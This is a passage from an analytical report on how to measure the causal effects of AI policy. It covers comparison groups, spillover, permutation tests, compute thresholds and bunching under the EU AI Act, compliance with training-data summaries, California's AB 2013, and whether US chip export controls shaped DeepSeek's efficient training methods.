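One difficulty is that the EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that 40% of the reductions made by then had come before the programme, and that companies outside it were responsible for 26%. These two categories may overlap, so the cuts participants made after the programme began account for between 34% and 60% of all the reductions. That share does not measure the programme's effect, because participants might have continued to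 cut releases without it.

An early study found that participants reduced their releases more than non-participants did. But Innes and Sam (2008) note that later work found no such effect after accounting for changes common to all companies in a given year.

*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) looked at individual plants instead of whole companies. It covered 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies. All the companies had joined the programme, but only some of the plants had made their own commitments. National releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47% over the life of the programme, but the study found no link between a plant's own commitment and the decline in its releases.

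Bi and Khanna (2012; a different Khanna) also studied plants but found significantly faster reductions at those that took part. Their comparison included plants whose parent companies had never joined, which may explain the disagreement. If a company that joins cuts releases at all of its plants, whether or not they take part, comparing plants within that company will show no effect. Comparing its plants with other companies' plants will show one, but that comparison is more exposed to self-selection because the companies that joined may have been planning cuts anyway.

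*Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* (2017) reports a larger figure. Plants that joined the programme and adopted practices to prevent pollution cut their releases by 52% compared with plants that did neither. The groups differ in both participation and practices, so the whole 52% can't be attributed to the programme. Participants were 38% more likely to adopt such practices, but that may again be partly because of who chose to join.

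Researchers can reduce self-selection bias by studying the effect of being invited instead of the effect of joining. In 2007, Ohio invited 100 of its largest polluters to a similar programme. Forty-four of them joined, along with nine other plants. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that invited plants significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. One possible reason is that the invitation told them the regulator was watching. A study that only compared plants that joined with those that declined could have missed this effect. Ohio had picked the plants for their high emissions, though, so some might have improved anyway through regression to the mean.

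For an AI pledge, a researcher could likewise compare the companies that a government approached with those it did not. The companies would not have chosen their own group, but the researcher would still have to account for how the government chose them, since governments usually approach the biggest developers first.

### Spillover

Comparisons also go wrong when the intervention changes the comparison group. Because AI developers often sell one model worldwide, a comparison between places may show no difference even if a local rule changed how they trained it. A developer outside the rule's reach can also copy the change or build its product on the changed model.

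If the rule has an effect *e* on the exposed group and a share *s* of that effect spills over to the comparison group, difference-in-differences gives:

**estimated effect = e × (1 − s)**

For example, if a rule adds 8 days of testing at the developers it covers and 6 days at the others, *s* is 75% and the estimate is 2 days. If the effect spills over fully, the estimate is zero no matter how large the real effect is.

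The GDPR had some spillover of this kind. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that websites for audiences outside the EU also cut their connections to web technology companies after the law. Multinational companies often apply EU-level protections everywhere because it is simpler. But US websites still have far more tracking than European ones, so the spillover was incomplete.

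*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) provides another check. If websites had applied the law fully to all their users, people outside the EU should have changed their behaviour equally on European and other sites. Instead, their average weekly visits fell by about 322,000 on European sites and rose by about 234,000 on the others, which counts against complete spillover. However, some people may have moved from European sites to the others. This would make the estimated effect too large, because each visit that moved would count as both a loss for European sites and a gain for the others. Likewise, if a safety rule pushed risky training from the developers it covered to those it did not, the difference between them would exaggerate the rule's effect.

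Researchers can look for a comparison group that the intervention is less likely to reach. Miller and colleagues compared European visitors to European sites with American visitors to sites elsewhere, and estimated a reduction of 2.9 trackers. If spillover had been hiding much of the law's effect, this reduction should have been larger than the original estimate of 3.9, although the two analyses count websites differently.

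AI developers that were less exposed to the intervention are usually also less similar to the ones it reached, which makes them a weaker comparison group in that respect. A Chinese company with no European customers may be out of reach of EU law, but it also has different funding, chips and domestic rules.

### How little a handful of companies can prove

Even with a good comparison group and no spillover, signers and other companies may differ by chance when there are only a few of them. A *permutation test* shows how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The researcher keeps each company's change fixed, tries every way of dividing the companies into signers and others, and recalculates the gap each time.

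With three signers among six developers, there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to divide them into signers and non-signers. Suppose the signers gained 12, 9 and 7 days of testing and the others gained 6, 4 and 2. No other division produces as large a gap, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. It can't be lower, no matter how much the signers improved. If the non-signer that gained 6 days had gained 8 instead, swapping it with the signer that gained 7 would produce a larger gap, and the p-value would be 0.10. A two-sided test, which also counts large gaps in the opposite direction, can't go below 0.10.

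| Signers | Others | Possible divisions | Lowest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 2 | 36 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

A popular pledge is especially hard to evaluate. If nine of ten developers sign, the test can't give a p-value below 0.10, because the comparison group contains only one developer.

The seven signatories and two non-signatories of the EU code fall in the third row. There are 36 ways to choose two of these nine developers as the non-signatories, and eight of them would have produced a gap at least as large as the 16.6 points credited to the code. The p-value is therefore 0.22, so chance could easily explain the result.

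The test treats every division of developers into the two groups as equally likely, as it would be under random assignment. When companies choose whether to sign, a low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but does nothing to rule out self-selection.

### Phased entry and random audits

A regulator that has to audit ten developers but has staff for only five audits a year could choose the first five at random. For a year, the other five would show what happens without an audit. The groups could still differ by chance, but the permutation test would allow for this, and the 252 ways to divide the ten developers are enough for a low p-value if the effect is large. A law that takes effect for the whole sector on the same day leaves no comparison group unless a legal threshold exempts some developers.

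Auditing developers one at a time in random order creates even more possibilities. Six developers can be ordered in 720 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001 instead of 0.05. The agency would have to measure practice at all six before the first audit and again after each one. With only six companies, a small effect could still easily go unnoticed amid the ordinary variation in their practice.

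The agency could also arrange ten developers in five similar pairs and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair goes first. This makes the two groups more alike, but it allows only 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible divisions, so the p-value can't go below about 0.03. For small groups, the similarity may matter more than the number of possible divisions.

The agency would need the same information from developers it had not yet audited. If auditors find practices that unaudited developers also follow but haven't reported, an audit could seem to improve practice when it only improved the records. Asking all ten developers for the same testing logs from the start would reduce this problem.

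Developers may also prepare while they wait to be audited, as some English hospitals may have done. The comparison then shows the effect of being audited earlier, which is smaller than the effect of having audits at all. Publishing the audit order in advance could help a little, since a developer that knows its audit is two years away has less reason to prepare immediately.

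## Using the terms of a rule when it covers the whole sector

Even a law that applies to every large developer from the same day makes distinctions that researchers can use in place of the missing comparison group. It may exempt models below a certain size, require one kind of disclosure but not a similar one, or allow fines only from a year after a duty begins.

### Just above and just below a threshold

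The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and meet the Act's other safety duties. A model that took slightly less compute escapes the presumption, although it may be almost identical. *Regression discontinuity* compares cases on either side of such a line:

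**effect at the threshold = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it**

To estimate the two expected outcomes, researchers usually fit one trend line to the cases below the threshold and another to those above, then read off both values at the threshold. They need the trend lines because larger models may get more testing even without the rule. The EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model above the threshold, according to Kodama and Chen. Suppose evaluators get an average of 8 days with models between 5 and 10 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and 15 days with models between 10 and 15 × 10<sup>24</sup>. On both sides, testing increases by 0.8 days for every extra 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The midpoints of the two groups are 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP apart, so size accounts for 4 days of the 7-day difference, and the jump at the threshold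 is 3 days.

The EU's AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold, so not every model above it may be subject to the duties. If the share of models subject to them jumps from 0 to 75% at the threshold, and the outcome jumps by 3 days, the effect on a model that is subject to the duties is 3/0.75 = 4 days.

The method assumes that developers don't choose which side of the threshold their models fall on, but they do decide how much compute to use. If the developers that care least about testing stop just short of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the models above the threshold will come from more careful companies. Testing would then jump at the threshold even if the law had no effect on it.

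There are also few models near the threshold to compare. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer's largest training run goes from 20% below any threshold to 20% above it in about three and a half months. Most models near the threshold at any time will therefore come from smaller developers or be the smaller models of large ones.

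California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP already covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, so their largest training runs use at least ten times as much compute as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An effect estimated at the EU threshold is therefore weak evidence of how the Act affects these companies' leading models.

### Bunching below the line

If developers shrink their models to stay below a threshold, that spoils a regression discontinuity, but it is also an effect of the law. *Bunching* is an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a legal threshold. To measure it, researchers sort models into bins by training compute and fit a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold. The curve shows how many models to expect in each bin if the threshold did not exist. The *excess mass* B is the surplus in the bins just below the line, and b expresses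 it relative to the expected number per bin:

**B = observed models just below − expected models just below**

**b = B / expected models per bin**

In this invented example, the threshold is at 10 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP:

| Training compute (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 | 12–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed models | 10 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Expected models | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

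The excess mass is 16 − 8 = 8 models, and b is 8/8 = 1, so the last bin below the line holds twice as many models as expected. The two bins just above the line hold 5 + 3 = 8 fewer than expected. This suggests that developers shrank eight models that would otherwise have been slightly over the line. If 12 models had been missing above it, developers might have cancelled the other four or kept them out of the EU. If none had been missing, the surplus would probably have some other cause, such as developers' preference for round numbers.

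Bunching can also come from the way developers count compute. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They also opposed counting fine-tuning (further training after the main run), whereas a recital of the AI Act suggests including it. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, but in one large case it added 14%. Adding 14% to a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of initial training would bring it to about 10.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so whether it exceeded the Act's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold would depend on the counting rule. Developers now use more reinforcement learning after the initial training, so the choice of rule probably matters more than it did in 2024.

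Outsiders' estimates are too rough for this method. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model at 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could appear anywhere from about 5 to 19 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The eight extra models would then spread over about 14 bins, and the peak would disappear.

Even exact figures would be weak evidence if they covered only a few models. When the expected number of models in a bin is 8, chance alone produces 16 or more less than 1% of the time. When the expected number is 1, chance alone produces 2 or more about 26% of the time. In both cases the count is at least double the expected number, so b is 1 or higher.

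A convincing study would need the exact compute, counted the same way, of every model within a factor of two or three of the threshold. It would also need similar figures from before developers knew about the threshold, to show whether they already favoured that size. The Commission can't get all this from the notifications it receives, because developers below the threshold don't have to send any. Companies that rent out computing power could help. Heim and Koessler note that these companies can verify how much a customer used without revealing proprietary details.

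California's compute threshold is less suitable for measuring bunching because it applies to the developer instead of the model. A company that has already started one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gains nothing by keeping the next one smaller, so only companies that have never crossed the threshold have a reason to stay just below it.

The state's $500 million revenue threshold looks better for regression discontinuity because it depends on revenue in the previous calendar year, and companies rarely turn customers away. A company that gave up $20 million in sales to stay below the threshold would lose far more than the maximum fine of $1 million per violation, although complying has other costs. But probably few companies have both a large enough model and revenue near $500 million. New York and Illinois will use the same revenue threshold from 2027, so any jump at the threshold from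 then on could reflect all three laws.

### A similar practice the rule leaves out

A law that applies to every developer may still name one practice and leave out another. The omitted practice can serve as a *negative control outcome*, which is something that rival causes would change but the law would not. If it changes as much as the named practice, the law probably didn't cause either change.

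The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't require developers of closed models to publish parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model). Suppose the share of new models with a data summary rises from 10% to 70% after the law, while the share with a published parameter count rises from 20% to 30%. If other pressures for openness affect both disclosures equally, they account for 10 points of the increase in data summaries, and the law accounts for the other 50.

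Anthropic published the EU summary for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. This is weak evidence against a general turn towards openness, because it concerns only one model and because parameter counts may be so useful to rivals that a company would keep them secret even as it became more open about other things. The chips used for training might be a better control, since developers have sometimes disclosed them.

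The control also has to be unaffected by the law. If companies responded to the law by cutting every disclosure it did not require, they would publish parameter counts less often. Subtracting that fall would exaggerate the law's effect on data summaries.

### Training-data summaries in the EU

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce it. Models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office supplied a template that covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (data produced by other models).

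At first the leading developers did not comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only short descriptions of the data. OpenAI and Google had done largely the same before the law.

The following month, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries and found five, which they assessed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Four were from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the open project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The fifth was a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not labelled as the required summary. The researchers scored each document on up to 242 questions. The first four scored between 82% and 93% for transparency, and Microsoft's scored 33%.

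The duty alone therefore produced no visible change in the leading developers' disclosure for at least five months. The same three researchers argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that cost was a poor excuse, since small teams had published good summaries. They suspected the large companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

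The situation had changed by the time the Commission's powers began. On 7 August 2026, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that a new search had found 39 summaries, with 20 missing. By early December, the group's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The number of summaries had roughly doubled, but their share of the combined total had fallen from 66% to 63%, so compliance had probably not spread to a larger share of models.

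These percentages are rough, because one summary can cover several models. Google publishes a single document for a whole family, and 14 of the 46 models on the missing list are Google's. The summaries are also hard to find, so some may have existed before the researchers located them. In August they found only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December they had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Those three companies may have published summaries in response to the new powers, or the researchers may have searched better.

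The dates on individual summaries are more informative. The table uses OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the Lab's pages on Gemma 4, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.5 and an earlier version of the GPT-5.5 summary.

| Model | Released | Date on summary | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | None found | – |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days |
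| Gemma 4 (Google) | 2 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 120 days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 26 June 2026, then 29 July | 64 days to the June version |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 23 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None |

In this small sample, summaries came months late for older models and almost immediately for models released just before or after enforcement began. Anthropic published summaries for Opus 4.7 and several later models, but the Lab has found none for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which the duty also covers.

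The level of detail hardly changed. The template asks for the most relevant domain names that the developer scraped, but OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 lists types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. OpenAI prepared the Astra summary a month after enforcement began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had already sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Yet the Astra summary describes scraped sites and public datasets in almost the same words. It gives an exact cut-off date for some of the data, but the Lab gave both summaries a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

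The EU law almost certainly caused these documents to exist. They follow the AI Office's template question by question and state when each model entered the EU market, which a company would have little reason to do without the law. Their timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement mattered much more to large developers than the duty alone. But the documents don't show that any developer trained on different data because of the law.

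### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, is another possible cause of the European summaries. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including the sources of their datasets and whether the data contains personal information. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law covers systems released since 2022 and has no company-size threshold. Researchers therefore cannot use company size as the cut-off for a regression discontinuity.

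OpenAI and xAI have posted disclosures for California, but these list only broad categories of data, such as public internet material. California's law may have made the European summaries easier to write, since some of the questions overlap. The law does not explain why OpenAI and Google used the EU's template for their European summaries and dated them June and July, six or seven months after California's requirement took effect.

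xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law violates its right to free speech and is too vague. A federal judge refused to block enforcement temporarily on 4 March 2026. The appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

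If the court blocks enforcement against xAI alone, researchers will have one developer exempt from the law to compare with the rest. The comparison would be poor because xAI chose to challenge the law and was probably already less willing to disclose its data. The lawsuit is evidence that xAI expected full compliance to be burdensome, but it can't show how much xAI would have disclosed without the law.

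### Changes just before a deadline

OpenAI's and Google's current summaries for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 carry the dates 29, 30 and 31 July 2026, the last three working days before the Commission's powers began. Such clustering is good evidence that a deadline affected when companies acted, but weaker evidence that they would not have acted without it.

Suppose one developer a month normally starts publishing its test results, but seven start in the month before a legal deadline. If nobody else starts in the following six months, the total is seven, the same as it would have been without the deadline, so the law has only brought the changes forward. If developers instead keep starting at the usual rate, the total reaches 13, and the law has added six. Someone looking only at the month before the deadline can't tell these cases apart.

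An enforcement deadline can also delay changes. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when the duty to publish a summary already applied, but did not publish the summary until shortly before enforcement began. The summary is an addition relative to a world without the law, but the one-year grace period may have delayed it by more than seven months compared with a law enforceable from the first day.

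The dates on these summaries can mislead. The Lab assessed the GPT-5.5 summary on 9 July, in a version dated 26 June. The current version is dated 29 July but is still labelled version 1. Anyone who relied on that date would mistake a revision for a first publication and overstate the clustering. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July, a month before the deadline. Archived web pages can help establish when a document first appeared.

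Other events may also fall near the deadline. OpenAI's August pause in training came close to the start of EU enforcement, but the Hugging Face breach explains it better. A document that copies a law's wording is easier to attribute to that law than a change in safety practice that several events could have prompted. The same caution applies to the safety frameworks that companies published around the Seoul deadline. Placebo dates can show how often companies publish several documents within a few days of each other without a deadline.

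The EU's rules on older models allow a further test, because models released before 2 August 2025 have an extension to 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify. Researchers could compare models that the same developers released shortly before and shortly after the cutoff. If only the later models have summaries, general openness is an unlikely explanation, since it should affect both groups. Summaries for the earlier models might then appear in a cluster in late July 2027. Developers may have rushed some releases to qualify for the extension, though, so it would make sense to check first for an unusual number of releases just before the cutoff.

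## Whether export controls changed how Chinese developers train models

Many people claim that, since October 2022, US export controls on AI chips have pushed Chinese developers towards training methods that need less computing power. The US government introduced the controls to slow China's progress in AI, so the people who credit them with this change are mostly critics of the policy.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls China's efficient training methods a "direct result" of the controls and argues that "scarcity fosters innovation". Fortune (2026) says only that the controls may have helped. It quotes Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who linked smart algorithms to researchers being "limited in compute". Nvidia makes the chips under control, so Huang had a commercial reason to oppose the restrictions. The Internet Governance Project (2025) cites a researcher who has worked in both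 the US and China and found that US labs prioritise scale, while Chinese labs try to get the most out of each chip.

The rules changed several times, so "without the controls" can mean several things.

| Date | Change in US rules | Consequence for Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | They can buy Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips |
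| October 2023 | Ban extended to the H800 | They can still buy the H20, with about 15% of the H100's computing performance |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Making AI chips in China becomes harder |
| January 2025 | Licences for chip exports to many more countries | Little, as the US rescinded the rule in May before its main duties applied |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies | Renting US chips abroad becomes harder |

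These details come from RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Developers also had ways around the rules. DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls, according to RAND. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia. How much the controls limited a developer therefore depended on what chips it had stockpiled, rented or smuggled, which outsiders rarely know.

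### Why scarce chips might lead to efficient training

Export controls could change training methods in two ways. Developers may look for methods that need less computing if they can't get enough chips, or less communication if their chips exchange data slowly. The H800 mainly created the second problem. RAND says it matches the H100's performance, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia had cut the speed of NVLink, which connects the chips inside a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the rules.

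It is less obvious than it sounds that scarcity encourages efficiency. The value of an efficient method depends on how many chips it is used on:

**value of a method = share of computing saved × chip-hours available × value of a chip-hour**

Export controls give a developer more reason to find methods that save computing only if chip-hours gain value by a larger factor than their supply shrinks. Suppose a developer has 90 million chip-hours a year, worth $2 each, and a method saves 30% of the computing. The method is worth $54 million. If controls cut the supply to 30 million hours and each hour is now worth $4 to the developer, the method is worth only $36 million, so there is less reason to develop it. If each hour is worth $8, the method is worth $72 million and there is more reason. Chip-hours may well gain that much value for a company that can't buy more chips at any price, but this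 is an assumption.

RAND similarly objects that if less computing power led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, and they don't. Scarcity also limits the experiments developers need to discover efficient methods.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek is the main example in this debate, partly because it publishes unusually detailed accounts of its training. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model trained on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

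That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that final training runs took up less than half of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek was similar, the computing behind V3 cost more than twice that figure.

V3 combines four kinds of method:

- A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 uses one shared expert and 8 of 256 others at a time, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any token. Zhao and colleagues put its training at about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs 2,448 billion because it is *dense*, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token.
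- *Low-precision arithmetic* uses shorter numbers. V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. The rounding errors can disrupt training, so DeepSeek scales numbers in small groups and adds up the results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.
- *Compressed attention* shrinks the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps while writing. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the same Llama model. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it can also speed up reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate large numbers of answers.
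- *Custom communication code* moves data between chips while they are computing. V3's experts sit on different chips, and exchanging data between them takes about as long as the computing itself. If each takes 10 milliseconds, doing both at once cuts the total from 20 milliseconds to about 10.

### Choices that fit only the restricted chips

A method that helps only on an H800 is good evidence that the controls changed how developers train models, because price competition or general progress are unlikely to have led a developer to adopt it. If a method saves computing on any chip, developers could have adopted it for many reasons.

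*Tensor parallelism* splits the work within each layer of a model among several chips, which must constantly exchange results. DeepSeek avoided it when training V3 because, according to Zhao and colleagues, it is inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink. This is the clearest case of a training choice that followed from the controls.

Another of V3's design choices is weak evidence for an effect of the controls, because it should be at least as useful on an H100 as on the H800. V3 sends each token to experts on at most four of eight servers, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a way of working with the H800's uneven links. In each direction, data moves at 200 gigabytes per second inside a server but only 50 between servers, so it is quicker to send a token to a server once and pass it around inside. An H100's internal links would run at 450 gigabytes per second, making them nine times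 as fast as the links between servers instead of four times.

The 8-bit arithmetic is also hard to attribute to export controls. DeepSeek had to work around the limited precision with which the H800 adds up 8-bit results. Zhao and colleagues trace this limit to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the full-capability H100. A method can therefore be specific to certain hardware without being a response to export controls.

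| Choice in V3 | Where it helps | Evidence for an effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Chips with slow links inside the server | Strong |
| Communicating while computing | Any large cluster, but more so with slow links | Moderate |
| Limit on servers per token | Clusters with slower links between servers than inside them | Weak |
| Higher-precision addition | Nvidia's Hopper chips, restricted or not | Weak |
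| Mixture of experts | Any chip | Weak |
| Compressed attention | Any chip | Weak |

The controls also limited the number of chips DeepSeek could use. Zhao and colleagues write that V3's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the total to just over 2,000. With all 16,384, DeepSeek could have finished the main part of the training in about a week instead of 54 days, or trained a much larger model. Mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic would still have been useful with more chips, so the limit does not show that DeepSeek would otherwise have trained without them.

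### Other reasons for efficient training

Most of the general methods are older than the controls. The V3 report cites work on mixture-of-experts models from 2017 to 2021 and on low-precision training from 2017 and 2019. The controls could still have led Chinese developers to adopt these methods sooner, but companies that could buy any chip adopted them too. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, in December 2023, a year before V3. Meta adopted the design for Llama 4 in April 2025, though it may have been influenced by DeepSeek.

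Low-precision training is a better example for supporters of the claim. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues say no large open model had used it before V3. US companies may have used it in closed models without disclosing it.

Some Chinese developers still used less efficient designs under the same controls. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in 2024, is a dense model that needs 394 billion operations per token. DeepSeek-V3 needs fewer, although it has over nine times as many parameters. Even if the controls explain all of DeepSeek's choices, they had not yet changed training practice across the sector.

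Training was also becoming more efficient everywhere. RAND reports that over 12 years, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. V3's training looks efficient even against this trend. It came out five months after the Llama model, and at that rate it would have needed about 35% less computing. V3 used 90% fewer operations per token, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. A saving that large would take 26 months at the trend rate.

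However, Llama 3.1 is a poor guide to what was possible in 2024. Meta chose a dense design when alternatives were available, so part of the gap reflects that choice. Showing whether Chinese developers pulled ahead of the trend after October 2022 would require comparing many pairs of models with similar performance.

Price competition could also have changed how Chinese developers train models. DeepSeek's V2, the predecessor to V3, set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024. It already used compressed attention, which makes serving customers cheaper. Commercial pressure would explain that choice at least as well as a shortage of training chips. But export controls may have acted partly through price competition, if scarce chips made it more important for Chinese companies to serve each customer with fewer of them.

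Another explanation is DeepSeek's origin in High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading firm. Gregory Allen of CSIS, in written testimony to a US House committee, traces some of DeepSeek's methods to that firm. Algorithmic trading firms often run their own data centres and look for unorthodox ways to make them faster. High-Flyer therefore had reasons to care about efficiency that were unrelated to export controls, and most other Chinese developers did not share this background.

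### Comparing Chinese and US developers

A difference-in-differences analysis would need comparable figures on training efficiency in both countries before and after October 2022, and no such series seems to exist. The available data on capabilities mostly start too late. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. A stable gap could mean that the controls made no difference, or that they reduced Chinese developers' computing power while better methods made up for the loss.

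The gap in spending is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) combined. If a Chinese developer really trains with a tenth of the computing, being seven months behind explains only part of the difference. With a halving every eight months, matching a seven-month-old model takes about 55% of the original computing:

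2<sup>−7/8</sup> ≈ 0.55

That leaves a factor of about 5.5 to explain. More efficient training may explain part of it, but Anthropic's spending also covers serving customers and running experiments, so the gap in training spending could be much smaller than tenfold.

Some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese training may also come from *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule partly because safeguards against distillation have become more effective. If they are right, some of that efficiency came from using the results of expensive American training. The controls may have made distillation more attractive, but a developer with plenty of chips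 would also save money by distilling.

Records of computing power are patchy too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10% to 20% of China's total. It notes that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, especially if they used smuggled chips, but it found little effect on its coverage.

Spillover can also distort any comparison between the countries. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and RAND points out that US companies can use the same discoveries to train more powerful models with their larger supply of chips.

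### Chinese models in 2026

Newer models help distinguish lasting changes from adjustments to the H800. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that the company previewed in April. They keep the mixture-of-experts design but drop V3's limit on how many servers a token can be sent to. They also store most experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers and compress attention much further. With a million tokens of text, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs a tenth as much memory as the previous version to store its record of earlier tokens.

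All of these changes would be useful even without export controls. DeepSeek tested its new code, which overlaps communication with computation, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and found that models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with it in general use. It also adopted an attention technique for which it cites OpenAI, among others, so methods evidently spread in both directions.

V4 used far more computing than V3. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

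- V3: 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP
- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is a threefold increase in 16 months. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler estimated for the field, the increase would have been more than sixfold. A chip shortage would be expected to slow growth, but DeepSeek may also have chosen to use its computing power for experiments or reinforcement learning.

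There is more direct evidence of a shortage. DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for pricing its larger V4 model at up to 12 times the price of V4-Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei says its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, but Quartz (2026) reports that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown. Developers who move to Huawei chips also have to adapt their code to different software, which changes how they train models but doesn't necessarily make training more efficient. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

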